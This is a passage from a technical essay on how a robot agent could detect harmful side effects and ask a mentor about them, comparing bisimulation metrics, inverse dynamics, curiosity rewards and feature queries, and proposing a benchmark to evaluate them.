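*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the guarantee that each d_r bounds the difference in optimal value under its own reward. The maximum, d_max, therefore bounds that difference for every reward in the set. If d_max is small, two states have nearly the same optimal value whichever of these rewards the designer meant.

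Suppose the robot knows cell 1 with a red poster and no vase, and 𝓡 includes the reward of 1 per step for a whole vase. A new vase then changes the reward by 1 on every step the robot stays, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. The robot asks about the vase at any threshold below 10.

If 𝓡 also includes the reward of 1 per step for a red poster, a permanent change to a blue poster also gives a distance of 10. If someone draws a new poster at random before every step, the distance is only 1, because the current colour doesn't affect later ones. A threshold of 5 would separate the vase from the randomly drawn posters, but only because the change to the vase lasts longer.

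Enlarging the set of reward functions 𝓡 makes this worse. If 𝓡 contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1, then for any two different states, one of those functions assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second. All distinct states are then at least 1 apart, so at any threshold below 1 the robot asks about every change, however small. Even a generic pixel distance would trigger fewer questions.

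AUP also uses several rewards, but the poster's effect cancels out because AUP compares two futures that begin in the same state, with the same poster on the wall. A novelty score instead compares the present state with a stored one, where the poster may have been different.

The designer could multiply the poster reward by 0.01, which reduces its distance from 10 to 0.1, but this requires knowing that posters matter less than vases. If neither feature varied in training, candidate rewards drawn from the posterior of inverse reward design don't supply this knowledge, because the weights on both features come from the prior. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the policy-dependent metric from a single reward to many goals to recognise analogous tasks, but this metric too can reflect only the goals somebody has included.

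### Features the robot can control

The two additions that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong made to prevent collapse, action prediction and a curiosity reward, don't depend on the task's reward. For action prediction, also called inverse dynamics, a network g receives the encodings φ(s) and φ(s′) of two successive states and predicts the action between them, and the encoder pays a penalty proportional to the error:

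J = η · |a − g(φ(s), φ(s′))| / n,

where n is the number of components in the action and η sets the weight of the penalty. As Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note, predicting actions gives the encoder no reason to keep distractors that the agent can't influence.

In the corridor, this could preserve information about the vase. Going straight and going around both take the robot from cell 1 to cell 2, so the vase's condition reveals which action the robot took, but the robot's position doesn't. If the robot tries both actions equally often while the vase is intact, a network without information about the vase identifies the action correctly half the time, while one with that information always does.

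The benefit depends on exploration, though. If the robot goes straight 99 times out of 100, always guessing "straight" is right 99 per cent of the time, so the encoder gains little from recording the vase, and nothing if there was no vase in training. Even an encoder that keeps the vase doesn't indicate that breaking it is worse than crushing a leaf. Inverse dynamics also allows an encoder to drop information about things the robot can't influence, such as the exam sign.

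The curiosity reward, also called an intrinsic reward, is proportional to the squared difference between the predicted and actual next encoding, up to a fixed maximum. It makes rewards less uniform early in training, which counteracts collapse. But because the prediction is of encodings rather than images, if the encoder has already discarded the vase, breaking it produces no prediction error and no intrinsic reward. The reward should also fade as predictions improve, so it would no longer flag a side effect that has become routine.

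Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added random numbers to the inputs of several control tasks, in some tests at least two for every useful input. On the pole-balancing task with rare rewards, SAC succeeded only without the noise, while their method with intrinsic rewards succeeded with and without it. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, no method made progress without intrinsic rewards, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and more stable. Intrinsic rewards and inverse dynamics therefore reduce collapse while keeping most of the resistance to noise. None of these tasks included a harmful change that the reward ignored, so the case for detecting side effects this way relies on reasoning like the corridor example.

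### Asking which features matter

The mentor can say directly that vases matter and posters don't. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that changes only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. It asks about other features when permission might lead to a better plan. It chooses questions to minimise its maximum regret, the worst-case loss compared with a plan made in full knowledge of what the user allows.

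With this approach, the robot in the original example never asks about the poster, because the robot can't change it. It also doesn't need to ask about the vase unless going around, which is just as quick in the example, becomes much slower or impossible. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same researchers, deals with the case in which every known route has some unapproved effect. The robot can ask, for example, whether it may move a certain box. It tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

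Questions about features can save the mentor a lot of work because one answer applies to many states. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, the generic score triggered 85 requests about posters and vases. Two answers, one about posters and one about vases, could replace those requests.

Mindermann and colleagues' system instead chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about Alice's true reward. It can ask her to set the weight of a single feature while the others stay fixed. If it assigns a 50 per cent probability to her minding broken vases, a reliable yes-or-no answer provides 1 bit of information. If it assigns a 99 per cent probability to her not minding new posters, that answer provides only 0.08 bits. In simulations, questions chosen this way worked substantially better than random ones. Because the rule measures only uncertainty, it rates questions about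 posters and vases equally when the system is equally uncertain about both. A rule based on regret can favour the question whose answer could prevent more harm.

Both approaches need a list of features to ask about. Krakovna and colleagues object that this puts more work back on the designer, and a feature missing from the list is overlooked, just like one missing from the reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that giving feedback takes a lot of effort, especially if it requires constant attention, and that feedback may arrive late or be biased. The mentor and the agent may also describe the world differently. Telling the agent to "be careful with fragile things" helps little if its encoder doesn't represent fragility. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) explores another option, changing the surroundings, which is sometimes easier. In the corridor, that could mean moving the vase.

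Agents that learn to avoid mistakes don't necessarily learn to ask such questions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents partly on examples of tool use to avoid. None of the trained versions learned to ask on new tasks where the intended contact was ambiguous. The paper concludes, in line with earlier work, that agents need positive examples of asking.

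### A test that could compare the signals

A fair comparison needs harmless and harmful features, each of which is familiar in some runs and new in others. None of them should affect the training reward. Since impact scores and inverse dynamics depend on control, the test should also vary whether the robot can change the feature. With ideal estimates, and with thresholds low enough to catch a new vase, the predictions for a hybrid of generic and behavioural novelty and for an impact score would be:

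| Feature | Robot can change it | Harmful | Hybrid asks | Impact score triggers a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | no | no | only if new | no |
| Dry leaf on the floor | yes | no | only if new | yes |
| Vase | yes | yes | only if new | yes |
| Exam sign | no | yes | only if new | no |

Neither pattern matches the harm column. The hybrid should do better on new signs, and the impact score should do better on familiar vases. A test containing only posters and vases would make the impact score look perfect, because harm and control coincide in that pair. The researchers should also vary which colours and shapes are harmful from run to run, so that no method succeeds just because the harmful objects look stranger.

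All the methods should start from the same recorded experience and the same delivery policy. Researchers would set the thresholds on separate harmless scenes and adjust them until every method sends the mentor a request on, say, 1, 5 or 10 per cent of steps in a validation set with the same mix of features as the test. Questions about features also count as requests, even if the mentor answered them before the test began. Otherwise the count would leave out some of the information that the mentor gave to methods that rely on the mentor's statements.

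Comparing an agent with one that asks at random at the same rate shows how much of each result is due to timing. If the random agent asks with probability p on each step, and a request on any of k steps could still prevent the harm, it catches the hazard with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 5 per cent, it catches 5 per cent of hazards with one step of warning and about 40 per cent with ten. The test should therefore include hazards with different values of k and report the results for each separately.

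The main result would be the share of hazards for which the robot asked before causing harm, reported alongside the number of false alarms for each harmless feature. As in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a hidden score should record the harm, so that the robot can't make up for broken vases with faster deliveries.

Five vases in 1,000 steps would be too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. With 100 independent hazards and a true detection rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 · 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. At five hazards per 1,000 steps, collecting 100 would take about 20,000 steps for each combination of feature and familiarity, which is practical in simulation but slow and expensive with a real robot and real vases.
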